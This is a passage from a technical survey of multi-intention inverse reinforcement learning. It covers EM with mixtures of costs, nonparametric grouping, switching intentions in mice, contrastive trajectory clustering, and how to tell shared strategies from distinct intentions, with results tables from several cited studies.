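The estimated variance v is then always below 1.007 unless g is exactly 0. Starting from g = 0.5, the targets move to 0.58, 0.70, 0.88 and then 1.00, and v settles at about 0.007, the true variance within the groups. However, estimating v makes EM start slowly when the targets begin close together, because v is then nearly as large as in the pooled fit. From g = 0.01, EM would need more than 7,000 rounds, compared with two when v is fixed at the right value.

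If each component has its own variance, the engineer also needs to set a lower limit on that variance. Otherwise, a component's target could coincide exactly with one recording, and the likelihood would increase without bound as that component's variance shrank towards zero.

Wu and Zhou proved that EM with a random start comes close to the best possible accuracy for two equally common Gaussian groups with symmetric centres and a known variance. That accuracy may still be poor if the groups overlap heavily. The smallest separation that any method can detect shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of demonstrations, so detecting groups half as far apart takes about 16 times as many demonstrations.

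### Responsibilities in continuous control

For whole trajectories, the E-step needs the probability of every demonstration under every cost, and therefore the partition functions. Levine and Koltun's Laplace approximation gives a fast substitute. If uᵢ is the control sequence of demonstration i and Hᵢₖ is the Hessian of cost k there, the responsibilities become

rᵢₖ ∝ πₖ |Hᵢₖ|^(1/2) exp(−qᵢₖ),

qᵢₖ = ½ ∇cₖ(uᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢₖ⁻¹ ∇cₖ(uᵢ).

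As with a single cost, qᵢₖ is small near a local minimum, so a component gets a large responsibility for a demonstration that lies near a sharp local minimum of that component's cost. The M-step maximises the usual Laplace likelihood, with each demonstration weighted by rᵢₖ.

These responsibilities are exact when the costs are quadratic and the dynamics are linear. In other cases, like the Laplace likelihood, they leave out the probability that someone with cost k chooses that valley.

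Suppose two equally common groups of people may use either gap beside the obstacle. The left gap costs 3 less for one group and the right gap costs 3 less for the other, but the two costs have the same shape within each gap. About 95% of each group takes its preferred side, so a demonstration on the right should count 95% towards the group that prefers the right. But the two costs have identical gradients and Hessians there, so the Laplace responsibilities are 50% each. The same is true of every other demonstration, so the M-step solves the same problem for both components, and EM cannot separate the groups with any amount of data.

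This insensitivity to the choice of route is useful if the engineer wants to group people by driving style rather than by route. An aggressive driver on the motorway and another on a country road can belong to the same component. Levine and Koltun's three styles differ locally, in how the car is driven.

The approximation is also more likely to fail for a mixture than for a single cost. In a labelled fit, the algorithm evaluates each cost only at its own group's demonstrations, which should lie in its valleys, whereas the E-step evaluates each cost at all the demonstrations. If a cost is a bell-shaped dip around +1, it curves downward at −1, so the Hessian there is negative and the formula is undefined. Levine and Koltun's temporary curvature term would make the formula computable, but the size of that artificial term would then influence how demonstrations are assigned to groups. A simple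 alternative is to give a component no responsibility for a demonstration where its formula is undefined.

The engineer can include the choice of route by multiplying each Laplace term by the probability of that valley under cost k, or by estimating the whole partition function. *Guided Cost Learning* lists samples and approximate value functions as ways to estimate it. In a mixture, errors in the estimate affect every responsibility. If a sampler finds only one of two equal valleys, it halves the estimate of Zₖ and doubles the odds that component k produced each demonstration.

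### Puddles and highways

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested EM on small problems with discrete actions, where they could compute the probabilities directly. Their preferred method for fitting each reward assumes that a demonstrator chooses each action separately and favours actions with higher long-term reward. The probability of a trajectory is then the product of its action probabilities, so computing it requires no sum over trajectories.

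One test used a five-by-five grid with a start, a goal and some puddles in the middle. The data were 12 trajectories, five from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from an expert who ignored them. The data did not include labels for which expert produced each trajectory. The algorithm used five components and ran for ten rounds.

EM sorted the unambiguous trajectories correctly. It gave one of the puddle-ignoring expert's trajectories a probability of 0.3 of coming from the expert who avoided puddles, which is reasonable because either expert could have taken that path. Assigning each trajectory entirely to one group would hide this ambiguity and could distort the reward estimated for that group.

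The five components produced only two distinct policies, and the other three were copies. As with Gaussian mixtures, EM never separates identical components, so the copies persist. They don't affect the predictions, but because of them the number of components can't be taken as the number of intentions.

The other test was a driving simulator with a three-lane highway, an off-road lane on each side, and three actions: left, right and stay. One person imitated four kinds of driver:

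| Driver | Other cars | Off-road lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Avoids them | Avoids them |
| Student | Avoids them | Doesn't mind them |
| Demolition | Hits every one | Avoids them |
| Nasty | Hits every one | Doesn't mind them |

The experimenters ran EM for ten rounds with six components. They then gave the learner a new recording of the Student driver and scored the learner's driving by the Student's reward. When acting, the EM learner combined the component rewards according to their probabilities given the new recording. It performed clearly better than a learner that used only the new recording and one that pooled that recording with all the earlier ones as if a single intention had produced them all.

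Pooling should do badly here, since the driver tries to hit other cars in two of the four styles and to avoid them in the other two. The result therefore confirms that EM can undo averaging when intentions are nearly opposite, but it is weaker evidence about drivers who differ by degrees. The test recording also came from only one of the styles, and the same person acted out all four.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also tried seven learning methods inside EM. The two that maximise a likelihood, their own and maximum entropy, worked best. The derivation would suggest this, because each round is guaranteed to improve the fit only if the M-step increases the expected log likelihood.

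### Learning from recordings alone

Computing action probabilities usually requires a model of the environment and solving a planning problem for every reward the learner tries. *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) introduces a way to run EM without either, using only a fixed set of recordings.

Their method uses the fact that small changes to an optimal policy cannot increase its expected reward. It first fits a policy to each person's recordings by behavioural cloning, then estimates a matrix J that describes how the policy's expected features would respond to small changes in its parameters. If ω lists the weights of the reward the person is pursuing, Jω should be zero. An estimate of J from a limited number of recordings is never exact, so the method treats its errors as Gaussian and calculates how large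 an error in J each candidate ω would require for Jω to be zero. A candidate that requires only a small error gets a high likelihood, which replaces pₖ(τ) in the E-step.

Like the Laplace likelihood, this method checks only whether the demonstrator could have done better with small adjustments, so it ignores very different routes. It also computes one responsibility per person instead of one per recording. Pooling a person's recordings gives more evidence about what that person wants, but it requires knowing who made each recording and assumes that nobody's intention changes from day to day.

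Ramponi and colleagues tested it on a continuous version of the puddle grid. One simulated agent went straight through the puddles. Three others avoided them by different but equally good routes: one went up first, one went down first, and one chose at random. The method grouped the three avoiders together and sorted the agents more accurately than Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' algorithm, which had to divide the continuous actions into discrete ones. It was also much faster:

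| Recordings per agent | Ramponi and colleagues | Babeş-Vroman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 s | 61 s |
| 30 | 1.21 s | 69 s |
| 100 | 1.51 s | 93 s |

The grouping also improved the rewards. The method could not recover the correct weights from only the agent that always went up, but it could when it combined that agent with the one that always went down. A mixture of Gaussians over trajectories would need separate components for these two routes, whereas a mixture of costs can use both to learn one cost.

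The behavioural cloning step may be a weak point. If the assumed policy has only one mode, then even before EM begins, a person who sometimes goes up and sometimes goes down will look like someone who goes through the middle.

Ramponi and colleagues also applied the method to 14 Twitter accounts, using features such as the popularity of a post and how recently the user had last retweeted. With three components, it found groups of four, six and four accounts. In one group of four, popularity had a weight of 0.78 out of 1, and the accounts belonged to a bot, a company and two human-resources managers. This is encouraging because the algorithm was not given the account types. But the true intentions are unknown, and with so few accounts it is easy to find a plausible explanation for any grouping.

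### Bad local optima

EM can get stuck because its steps never lower the likelihood. Suppose a third group passes at +3, beyond a second obstacle, and the engineer uses three components with a noise level of 0.1. If two components start near −1 and the other starts at +2, the component at +2 is the closest to both remaining groups, so it has responsibility for both. Its target stays at +2, inside the second obstacle.

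Long demonstrations make this more likely, because small differences in probability multiply across actions. If one cost makes each of 100 actions 5% more probable than another does, it gets over 99% of the responsibility. With random starting costs, the first E-step can therefore assign nearly every demonstration confidently but arbitrarily, and the M-step then fits the costs to those arbitrary groups.

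The usual remedy is to run EM from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. This would work in the three-group example because the bad solution fits very poorly. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found in *LiMIIRL* that this remedy is not always reliable. In their experiments, many solutions had nearly the same likelihood but differed greatly in how well they recovered the rewards.

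They proposed a warm start instead. The algorithm computes each demonstration's total features, groups the demonstrations with a standard clustering method such as k-means, and uses the groups to set the starting proportions and rewards. It can fit a starting reward to each group or, to save computation, use the group's average features as the reward weights.

They tested this on a grid with three kinds of terrain and three intentions, each a preference for a different kind. They used 100 demonstrations and repeated the test on 100 random grids. In the table below, grouping error is 0 for a perfect grouping and about 1 for a random one. Reward loss is the true reward lost by acting on the learned rewards, after matching them to the true ones as favourably as possible.

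| Starting point | Rounds of EM | Time | Grouping error | Reward loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 137 s | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Warm start, fitted rewards | 3.4 | 33 s | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| Warm start, average features | 5.1 | 22 s | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| True labels, no EM | – | – | 0.04 | 3.65 |

With fitted rewards, the warm start did about as well as using the true labels. The average negative log likelihood on new demonstrations was 19.65 with the warm start and 20.05 with a random one, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. An engineer comparing likelihoods would therefore have had little evidence that the random starts gave worse rewards.

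Snoswell and colleagues also proved that starting from average features works under certain conditions. When the features of any typical demonstration in a group are used as reward weights, all the group's typical demonstrations must score higher than any trajectory outside the group, by at least a fixed margin. The typical demonstrations must also lie close together. Some demonstrations may be atypical, and the clustering may misplace a fraction δ of each group, as long as both fractions are below one half.

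The theorem then limits how much the next E-step will change the responsibilities. For K groups, the average total change per demonstration is at most

2δ + (1 − δ) · 2(K − 1)/(β + K − 1),

where β grows exponentially with the margin. With three groups, δ = 0.05 and β = 198, the limit is about 0.12, on a scale where the maximum is 2. Almost all of that comes from the clustering errors, which a larger margin cannot remove once they have been made. A small limit means that EM starts near a point where it would stop. It does not guarantee that this point is the best one, or that the rewards there are correct.

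Real data can violate the separation condition. Snoswell and colleagues applied the method to taxi routes in Porto, on a map of 292,604 road segments, and estimated that there were about three intentions. Starting from average features saved no time, taking 4.2 rounds compared with 3.3 from a random start. Fitting a reward to each initial group took 1.2 rounds and saved more than two hours. All three starting points ended with similar likelihoods and mostly similar rewards. Between 85% and 90% of the drivers preferred roads with higher speed limits, so the groups differed mainly in their secondary preferences, which may be why their features overlapped.

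### Overlapping demonstrations

People with different intentions often behave identically for part of a task. Drivers going to three different towns may all take the same road to the first exit. If the three destinations are equally common, the correct responsibility for each is one third up to that point. Once a driver leaves the shared road, an E-step that uses the whole trajectory can also assign the earlier part to that driver's destination.

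The problem is harder for algorithms that work with individual actions. Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022) studied it for continuous control with unknown dynamics in *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*. They note that guided cost learning uses a single Gaussian to estimate the partition function, and that this Gaussian fits demonstrations with several intentions poorly.

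EM-GAIL trains a separate policy for each intention and a classifier to distinguish the policies' actions from the demonstrated ones. In the underlying theory, the classifier also learns each partition function Z as an extra parameter. Maximum likelihood could not learn Z this way, because shrinking Z towards zero would make every demonstration look more probable. Classification avoids this problem because a Z that is too small also makes the policies' actions look like demonstrations. In practice, a neural network learns the classification directly, without calculating the partition functions.

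The E-step uses another network, which learns to recognise the intention behind an action. It trains on actions generated by the policies, which come with labels because each policy belongs to a known intention. The algorithm then applies the network to the unlabelled demonstrations to compute the responsibilities. If a policy imitates its group badly, the network learns from misleading examples and the responsibilities are less accurate.

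Bighashdel and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with up to four intentions. They compared the method with an ordinary Gaussian mixture fitted to the states and actions, and with InfoGAIL, which gives a single policy a latent code instead of using EM to separate the demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of demonstrated state-action pairs that each method assigned to the correct intention.

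| Simulated task | Gaussian mixture | InfoGAIL | EM-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, 2 intentions | 95.8% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Running robot, 3 intentions | 68.3% | 79.5% | 96.5% |
| Reaching arm, 2 intentions | 88.9% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Reaching arm, 3 intentions | 62.8% | 72.0% | 97.1% |
| Reaching arm, 4 intentions | 52.6% | 52.4% | 96.8% |

EM offered little or no advantage with two well-separated intentions, but a large one when there were more intentions and their demonstrations overlapped. Bighashdel and colleagues attribute the difference to InfoGAIL's reward, which includes a bonus for actions that reveal the intention. An action that suits several intentions equally well cannot receive the full bonus, so the reward discourages it even when the demonstrators took it. EM-GAIL makes a separate comparison with the demonstrations for each intention, and at the ideal solution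 it does not penalize shared actions.

Computer-trained experts supplied all the demonstrations, and the algorithm was given the number of intentions. People are less consistent, and their demonstrations may not fall into groups as clearly as those in the robot-arm task, which had four coloured balls to reach for.

### Large continuous state spaces

In the study of students choosing how to tackle probability problems, Islam extended EM to states described by 142 continuous features. An earlier EM method for similar data could use only 17 discrete features. The new method, EM-EDM, works from recordings alone. It replaces the inverse problem in the M-step with energy-based distribution matching, which fits a neural-network policy to each group's choices and also pushes the policy toward the kinds of states the students visited.

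The E-step multiplies the probabilities of a student's choices under each policy, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues do. At each decision, the student could solve the problem alone, watch the tutor solve it, or work on it with the tutor. Normalising over these three options is easy, so the method can handle many continuous features without an integral over continuous trajectories. It does not remove that integral for a robot arm or a car, where the actions are also continuous.

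Islam also tested whether groups found in one semester help predict the choices of later students. EM-EDM, trained on 24 students from spring 2021, predicted the choices of 29 students from spring 2022 with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for the same method with a single group. This test is stricter than mixing the two semesters, and the advantage of using multiple groups was slightly larger than in the mixed test. To keep this advantage in live use, the system would have to infer a new student's group from the choices that student had made so far.

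The data from both semesters covered only the 53 of 128 students who had learned well, so the groups describe different ways of succeeding. In the combined data, EM-EDM found four groups of 25, 13, 11 and 4 students, which did not differ significantly in test scores or study time. In the 2021 data alone, it found five groups, two of them with only two students each.

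## How many intentions there are, and when a group is only a strategy

Islam's method found five groups among the 2021 students, but only four after Islam added the 2022 students. New students can't remove an intention that somebody already had, so the number of groups an algorithm finds also depends on things other than the number of intentions, such as how much data there is, which costs the model allows and how the engineer sets up the algorithm. Even when the groups are real, people in different groups may want the same thing and go about it differently.

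### Too few components and too many

If a model has too few components, at least one cost averages over people with different aims. Extra components may become harmless copies of others, as in Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' puddle test, or they may split a real group. If they split a group, each cost has fewer demonstrations to learn from and may fit accidental differences between the parts.

Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested models with too few or too many components for the number of intentions, using a grid of 1,024 cells. Each intention gave a reward of 5 to one kind of cell, 0 to another and −10 to a third. They varied the number of intentions from one to six, with 16 demonstrations of each, and fitted models fixed at two or five components. The learned policies did worse in both cases.

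The likelihood of the training data alone can't determine the right number of components, because adding a component never lowers the best likelihood a mixture can reach. A common correction is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). In one form, it subtracts ½ log N from the log likelihood for each estimated parameter, where N is the number of demonstrations.

The number of intentions that BIC favours depends on which costs the engineer thought to include. A single quadratic cost has two parameters, a target and a weight. A mixture of two quadratic costs with the same weight has four: two targets, the weight and the proportion of people in each group. For a hundred positions from the obstacle example, the mixture's extra penalty is log 100, or 4.6, but its log likelihood is about 160 higher, so BIC clearly favours two intentions. The single cost a(y² − b)² also has only two parameters,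 a and b, and its log likelihood is less than one unit below the mixture's. When this cost is included, BIC favours one intention with two good routes.

Another common check is the likelihood of recordings that the algorithm did not use for fitting, which should stop rising once extra components fit only noise. In practice it may keep rising. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, modelled BridgeData V2, a large set of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control:

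| Number of intentions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood on new recordings | −2.52 | −1.81 | −1.43 | −1.17 | −0.97 | −0.82 |

They settled on four intentions that they could name: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling. With five or more, the segments became very short, and the new categories captured brief adjustments of the gripper. Part of the rise may also be an artefact, because the neural network that assigns an intention to each step takes the action at that step as input. With more intentions available, the network can more often assign one that favours that action.

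### The Chinese restaurant process

Some methods let the number of groups grow with the data. The Chinese restaurant process is a probability rule named after an imaginary restaurant where each new customer either joins an occupied table, with busier tables being more attractive, or starts a new one. Suppose an algorithm has sorted all but one of M demonstrations, and group k contains Mₖ of them. For the remaining demonstration, the rule gives

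P(join group k) = Mₖ / (M − 1 + α),

P(start a new group) = α / (M − 1 + α).

The concentration parameter, α, sets how readily new groups form. With α = 1, the rule produces on average about three groups for 10 demonstrations and five for 100, before the algorithm accounts for what people did. The algorithm then multiplies each group's probability by the likelihood of the demonstration under that group's cost.

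In the obstacle example, suppose that nine people have already passed, six of them in a group with target −1 and three in a group with target +1. If α is 1, the tenth person has a prior probability of 0.6 of joining the left-hand group, 0.3 of joining the right-hand group and 0.1 of starting a new one. This person passes at +1.3. The density there is 0.044 under the right-hand group's cost and practically zero under the left-hand group's. A new group's target could lie anywhere on a road 10 units wide, which gives a density of 0.1. The products are

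right-hand group: 0.3 × 0.044 = 0.013,

new group: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.010.

The tenth person therefore has a 57% chance of joining the right-hand group and a 43% chance of starting a new one. Somebody who passed at +1.0 would have a more than 99% chance of joining the right-hand group, and somebody at +1.5 would almost certainly start a new one. The choice of α matters most in borderline cases. For the person at +1.3, the probability of a new group is 7% if α is 0.1 and 88% if α is 10.

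Bighashdel and colleagues use this rule within EM. Their algorithm goes through the demonstrations one at a time, draws a group for each, deletes empty groups and updates the rewards. The rewards share most of a neural network but have separate final layers. To judge whether a demonstration needs a new group, the algorithm tries a freshly initialised final layer instead of averaging over all possible targets.

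With α = 1, the method handled changes in the true number of intentions better than the models fixed at two or five components. In a test with three intentions, values of α between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Smaller values produced fewer groups, larger values produced more, and both made the policies worse. The engineer still has to choose α, but one value can work for several different numbers of intentions.

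The main drawback is computation. In the more efficient of their two algorithms, every visit to a demonstration requires solving a planning problem for the candidate new reward. With 48 demonstrations and 200 passes through the data, that comes to 9,600 planning problems, plus those for the existing groups. Planning is quick on a small grid, but for a robot with continuous states and actions, each problem can require a full run of reinforcement learning.

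Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimated that one round of sampling in a related Bayesian method, with a planner in the loop, would take about 50 hours on 30,000 recorded steps of simulated robot control. A version that replaced planning with simple feedback rules that steer towards nearby subgoals ran quickly, but it put nearly all the demonstrations in one group in the reaching, pushing and hopping tasks. Islam notes that most methods for several intentions can handle only discrete states.

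### Intentions that change during a demonstration

The methods above give each demonstration one intention from start to finish. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) let the intention change at any step. They assume that the next intention depends only on the current one, with probability Λᵢⱼ of going from intention i to intention j.

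Their E-step computes the probability of each intention at every step, using the steps both before and after it. Suppose that intentions last 20 steps on average, so the probability of switching is 0.05 per step, and that an animal that clearly had intention 1 then takes an action four times as likely under intention 2 as under intention 1. Based only on the steps so far, the probability that it has switched is 17%, so one such action does not create a new segment. A second such action raises the probability to 51% and a third to 81%.

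The M-step updates the switching probabilities and refits each reward to the steps assigned to it. It assumes that an animal in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the long-term reward of that action. For any two actions a and b, this gives

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log π(a | s) − log π(b | s).

The frequencies of the recorded actions therefore determine the differences in Q, and the reward follows from a set of linear equations. This avoids solving a new planning problem for every candidate reward, but it requires a finite set of actions.

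Zhu and colleagues applied the method to mice exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. Ten mice had restricted access to water and ten did not. BIC favoured two intentions for each set of mice. The thirsty mice first headed straight for the water port and later returned to the entrance and stayed there. The other mice wandered through the labyrinth before returning. The method predicted the mice's movements better than an earlier one in which the reward changes smoothly over time. In a simulated test with abrupt switches, it also did better when both methods had only one intention, so part of its advantage probably came from how it fits rewards.

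Sheng and colleagues analysed the same thirsty mice with three intentions instead of two: seeking water, going home and exploring. Their network can store information about the past beyond the current intention, and it predicted the mice's movements better than another method that also uses past events. They chose three intentions partly because the task had two obvious events, reaching the water and reaching home, and partly to allow comparison with earlier work.

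These mice may not have changed their intention at all. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk gained nothing by waiting beside it. If the state included the time since the last drink and how thirsty the mouse was, one fixed reward could explain why the mouse approached the port and then left it. Likewise, a person who wants a cup on a shelf has to approach, grasp and carry it, but does not need a new aim for each phase.

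The same doubt applies to a second experiment with mice, in which only one of two spouts gave water and the experimenters switched spouts once a mouse had learned which one worked. BIC was consistent with either two or three intentions, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because they made more biological sense. In the "exploitation" intention, mice stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't, and 86% of their choices were correct. When "disengaged", they chose at random after an error (64% correct), and when "exploring", they kept changing spouts (56% correct). The mice could have wanted water throughout and changed only their attention or how they searched for it.

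### Grouping behaviour before learning rewards

EM groups demonstrations by the reward that best explains each one. CoMI-IRL, a method from Mone and colleagues, instead groups similar movements before learning any rewards. It does not need the number of groups to be specified in advance.

It begins by turning each trajectory into a short list of numbers called an embedding. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, reads the states and actions in order and produces a summary vector of length one. During training, each trajectory passes through the network twice with different connections randomly switched off, which gives two slightly different summaries, z and z′. The main part of the training loss is

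−log [exp(sim(z, z′)/ρ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ)/ρ)],

where sim measures how closely two summaries point in the same direction, ρ is a fixed setting, and the sum covers the other summaries in the batch. Minimising the loss brings the two summaries of one trajectory together and pushes different trajectories apart. Further terms bring short segments of a trajectory close to the summary of the whole. Because the network has to use features that persist throughout a trajectory, similar movements tend to end up near each other.

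The next stage links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours. If the resulting network falls into separate pieces, these become the groups. Otherwise, an algorithm looks for sets of trajectories with unusually many links among themselves. It tries many settings and keeps the grouping that changes least when the settings change slightly, so the user doesn't have to choose the number of groups.

Finally, the method learns one reward for each group. As in EM-GAIL, it trains a policy alongside a classifier, and the classifier supplies the reward. Mone and colleagues tried two versions of this step, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL).

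CoMI-IRL was tested on five simulated control tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each behaviour from computer-trained experts. A two-joint arm reached for one of six targets, and another arm pushed a cylinder to one of six places. The learner could not see which target was correct. The other tasks used a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a running robot called HalfCheetah, each of which could move forwards, move backwards or stay balanced.

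The comparison method, Ess-InfoGAIL, is related to InfoGAIL and requires the number of behaviours in advance, along with labels for a small share of the data. The experimenters left some behaviours unlabelled to make that number too low, and duplicated labelled demonstrations to make it too high. The table shows normalised mutual information, which is 1 when the groups match the experimenters' categories exactly and 0 when the two are unrelated.

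| Task (number of behaviours) | Ess-InfoGAIL set to 3 | Set to 6 | Set to 12 | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching (6) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Pushing (6) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker (3) | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hopper (3) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah (3) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL's score was highest in every task when it had the right number of codes, but even then it matched CoMI-IRL only on the hopper. With too few codes, demonstrations of the missing behaviours contaminate the others, and with too many, it has to use codes that the data do not need. On the hopper, which has three groups, Ess-InfoGAIL scored 0.58 with six codes. Cutting each group in half would still score 0.76, so Ess-InfoGAIL must have mixed behaviours together as well as splitting groups.

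The learned embeddings were not always necessary. Given the right number of groups, k-means, a standard clustering method, scored 1.00 without them on both pushing and the hopper. It scored only 0.43 on reaching and 0.53 on the walker, where the embeddings mattered more.

### Twelve groups for six goals

On the reaching task, CoMI-IRL found 12 groups instead of six. Mone and colleagues checked the elbow angles and found that the method had split each target's demonstrations in two by which way the elbow bent. Its score of 0.84 is exactly what a perfect split of six equal groups into 12 equal halves would receive, so the extra detail, not mistakes, kept the score below 1.

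Policies trained separately on each group kept that group's posture. For one target, the demonstrated elbow angles averaged −1.18 and +0.80 radians, and the two policies averaged −1.09 and +0.71. Ess-InfoGAIL's policy for the same target averaged −0.18, almost exactly halfway between the demonstrated postures, with a standard deviation of 0.18. These figures look more like averaging than the collapse to one posture per target that Mone and colleagues describe. A policy that alternated between the two postures would also have a mean near the midpoint, but its standard deviation across runs would be about 1 radian.

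The extra groups gave better control over posture but made the learned rewards worse. The true reward depended only on the distance between the hand and the target. A reward learned from elbow-up demonstrations also penalised the elbow-down posture, even with the hand in the right place. That posture never occurred in its training group, so the classifier could use the posture as a sign that a movement was not a demonstration.

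Mone and colleagues measured this with the EPIC distance, which compares two rewards while ignoring scale and some other differences that can't affect the best policy. It is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. They also combined the two rewards for each target by taking the higher one in every situation.

| Method on the reaching task | Separate rewards | Maximum of rewards |
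|---|---|---|
| CoMI-IRL with AIRL | 0.711 | 0.537 |
| CoMI-IRL with GAIL | 0.776 | 0.617 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL set to 6 | 0.621 | – |
| Ess-InfoGAIL set to 12 | 0.706 | 0.711 |

A single CoMI-IRL reward was no closer to the true reward than an unrelated one would be, and it was further away than the reward from Ess-InfoGAIL with six codes. Taking the maximum of the two CoMI-IRL rewards helped because an arm that reached the target in either posture got a high reward from at least one of them.

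The equivalent for costs is to take the minimum. In the obstacle example, the lower of 50(y + 1)² and 50(y − 1)² is zero at both −1 and +1, so it allows both routes. Averaging the costs would again favour the centre of the obstacle.

This repair works only if the engineer knows which groups share a goal. Mone and colleagues knew because they had trained the experts. If the two groups in the obstacle example have different targets, the minimum wrongly implies that each person would accept either gap. The rewards also need a common zero point. Adding 1,000 to one reward would not change the behaviour it produces, but the other would then have no effect on the maximum.

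### Telling a strategy from an intention

To check whether two groups share an intention, we can score each group's demonstrations under the other group's cost. If they score well, the groups probably do. But if they score badly, the cost may simply penalise unfamiliar behaviour, as the elbow-up rewards did.

As with the closed motorway route, changing the environment gives better evidence. Suppose somebody closes the gap to the left of the obstacle. If everyone has the same cost, with both gaps equally good, the people who used to pass at −1 will now pass near +1, with the usual spread of 0.1. If those people were instead aiming for −1 itself, with cost 50(y + 1)², they will keep as far left as they can and pass at about 0.51, right beside the obstacle. A few recordings are enough to distinguish the two cases.

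The change can also be gradual. If the left gap becomes worse by 2 units of the shared cost and somebody still uses it half the time, the maximum entropy model implies that this person prefers the left by about 2 units, assuming equally wide gaps. This estimate measures how much the difference matters to the person, which is more useful than a yes or no. A preference that disappears at the slightest inconvenience can count as a strategy for most purposes.

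The test has to involve the same people and give them time to notice and adapt, because a driver may keep taking a slower road for weeks out of habit. Testing the learned rewards on new random grids, as Bighashdel and colleagues did, shows whether the rewards generalise but not whether the demonstrators had different aims.

An engineer can also ask the person, for example, whether they mind which way the arm's elbow bends as long as the hand reaches the target. Mone and colleagues suggest comparing the groups their method finds with people's stated intentions, but leave this to future work.

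Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, came close to this in a table tennis study. They asked 28 people to demonstrate their preferred stroke and then rate a robot on how well it did the task and how well it matched their preference. The robot used a combination of learned strokes chosen to match the person's demonstration, one chosen to match it badly, or a policy trained from scratch.

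| Robot's policy | Task score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-matching combination | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Worst-matching combination | 59.5 | 70.3 |
| Trained from scratch | 56.6 | 90.0 |

The worst match scored 7 points lower on the task but 26 points lower on preference, so people noticed the style and judged it separately from success. The ratings do not show how many successful returns people would give up for the style they liked.

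### A shared task and a personal part

FLAIR, the method in the table tennis study, avoids an all-or-nothing choice between strategy and intention by using both a shared task reward and a personal style reward, as Chen and colleagues proposed for tennis players in 2020. Their method, multi-style reward distillation (MSRD), learns both rewards together and penalises the size of the personal rewards, so anything useful for every style tends to end up in the shared reward.

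MSRD lets all the demonstrations contribute to learning the task. Its tests included 20 ways of balancing a pendulum and two ways of moving a hopping robot. Its shared reward correlated with the true task reward at 0.998 for the pendulum and 0.943 for the hopping robot, compared with 0.51 and 0.89 for a single AIRL reward fitted to all the demonstrations. However, the experimenters produced the demonstrations by adding a diversity bonus to the task reward, so they knew that a shared task existed. They also gave the algorithm labels identifying the style of each demonstration.

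FLAIR doesn't need the labels and handles demonstrations as they arrive. It first looks for a combination of its existing policies that reproduces the new demonstration closely enough. If there is none, it trains a new policy and keeps it only if that policy matches the demonstration better than the best combination does. It then updates the shared and personal rewards. The threshold for "closely enough" has a similar effect to α in the Chinese restaurant process.

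In one test, the experimenters made 100 demonstrations from five basic policies, 95 of them by mixing the five in random proportions. FLAIR ended up with 17 strategies for the pendulum, 10 for a lunar lander and 6 for a two-legged walker. These counts are far below 100, but they all exceed the number of basic policies, and the pendulum count is more than three times that number.

A FLAIR combination is a weighted average of the policies' actions, so an equal combination of going left and going right would hit the obstacle. The comparison with the demonstration guards against this, because the resulting path would not match a demonstration that passed on one side. Averaging seems harmless in table tennis, where a combination of topspin and slice produced something like a push.

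Splitting the reward does not prove that the shared part is what people have in common. The person aiming for −1 has a total cost of 50(y + 1)², and there are many ways to divide it, including these:

| Shared cost | Personal cost | Average size of personal cost in own demonstrations | Best position by shared cost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50(y + 1)² | 0.5 | Anywhere |
| 50y² + 50 | 100y | 100 | Centre of the obstacle |
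| 50(\|y\| − 1)² | 200y if y is positive, otherwise 0 | 0 | Either gap |

The person aiming for +1 has the mirror-image personal cost in each case. All three divisions predict the same behaviour for both people, but a robot serving somebody new has only the shared cost to go on, and would act very differently under each division. MSRD measures its penalty on the behaviour of each style's own policy, which would favour the last division here. That choice is sensible if both people merely want to get past the obstacle, but if they have separate destinations on the two sides, the shared cost represents a common task that they don't have.

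### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Changing the environment doesn't reveal which of these divisions is right, because each person's total cost is the same in all three, so in any given environment the person would act the same way under each. Deciding which part is shared requires an assumption, such as that everybody puts the task first, or information from outside the demonstrations.

Behaviour also does not always distinguish what people want from what they can do or what they believe. One person may always bend the elbow upwards because of a stiff shoulder, but would be glad if a robot bent it the other way. Another may avoid the left gap because they wrongly believe it leads to a dead end. Both would seem to strongly prefer their usual option, even if it became much slower or harder. Asking them would help, and so would telling the second person that the gap is open.

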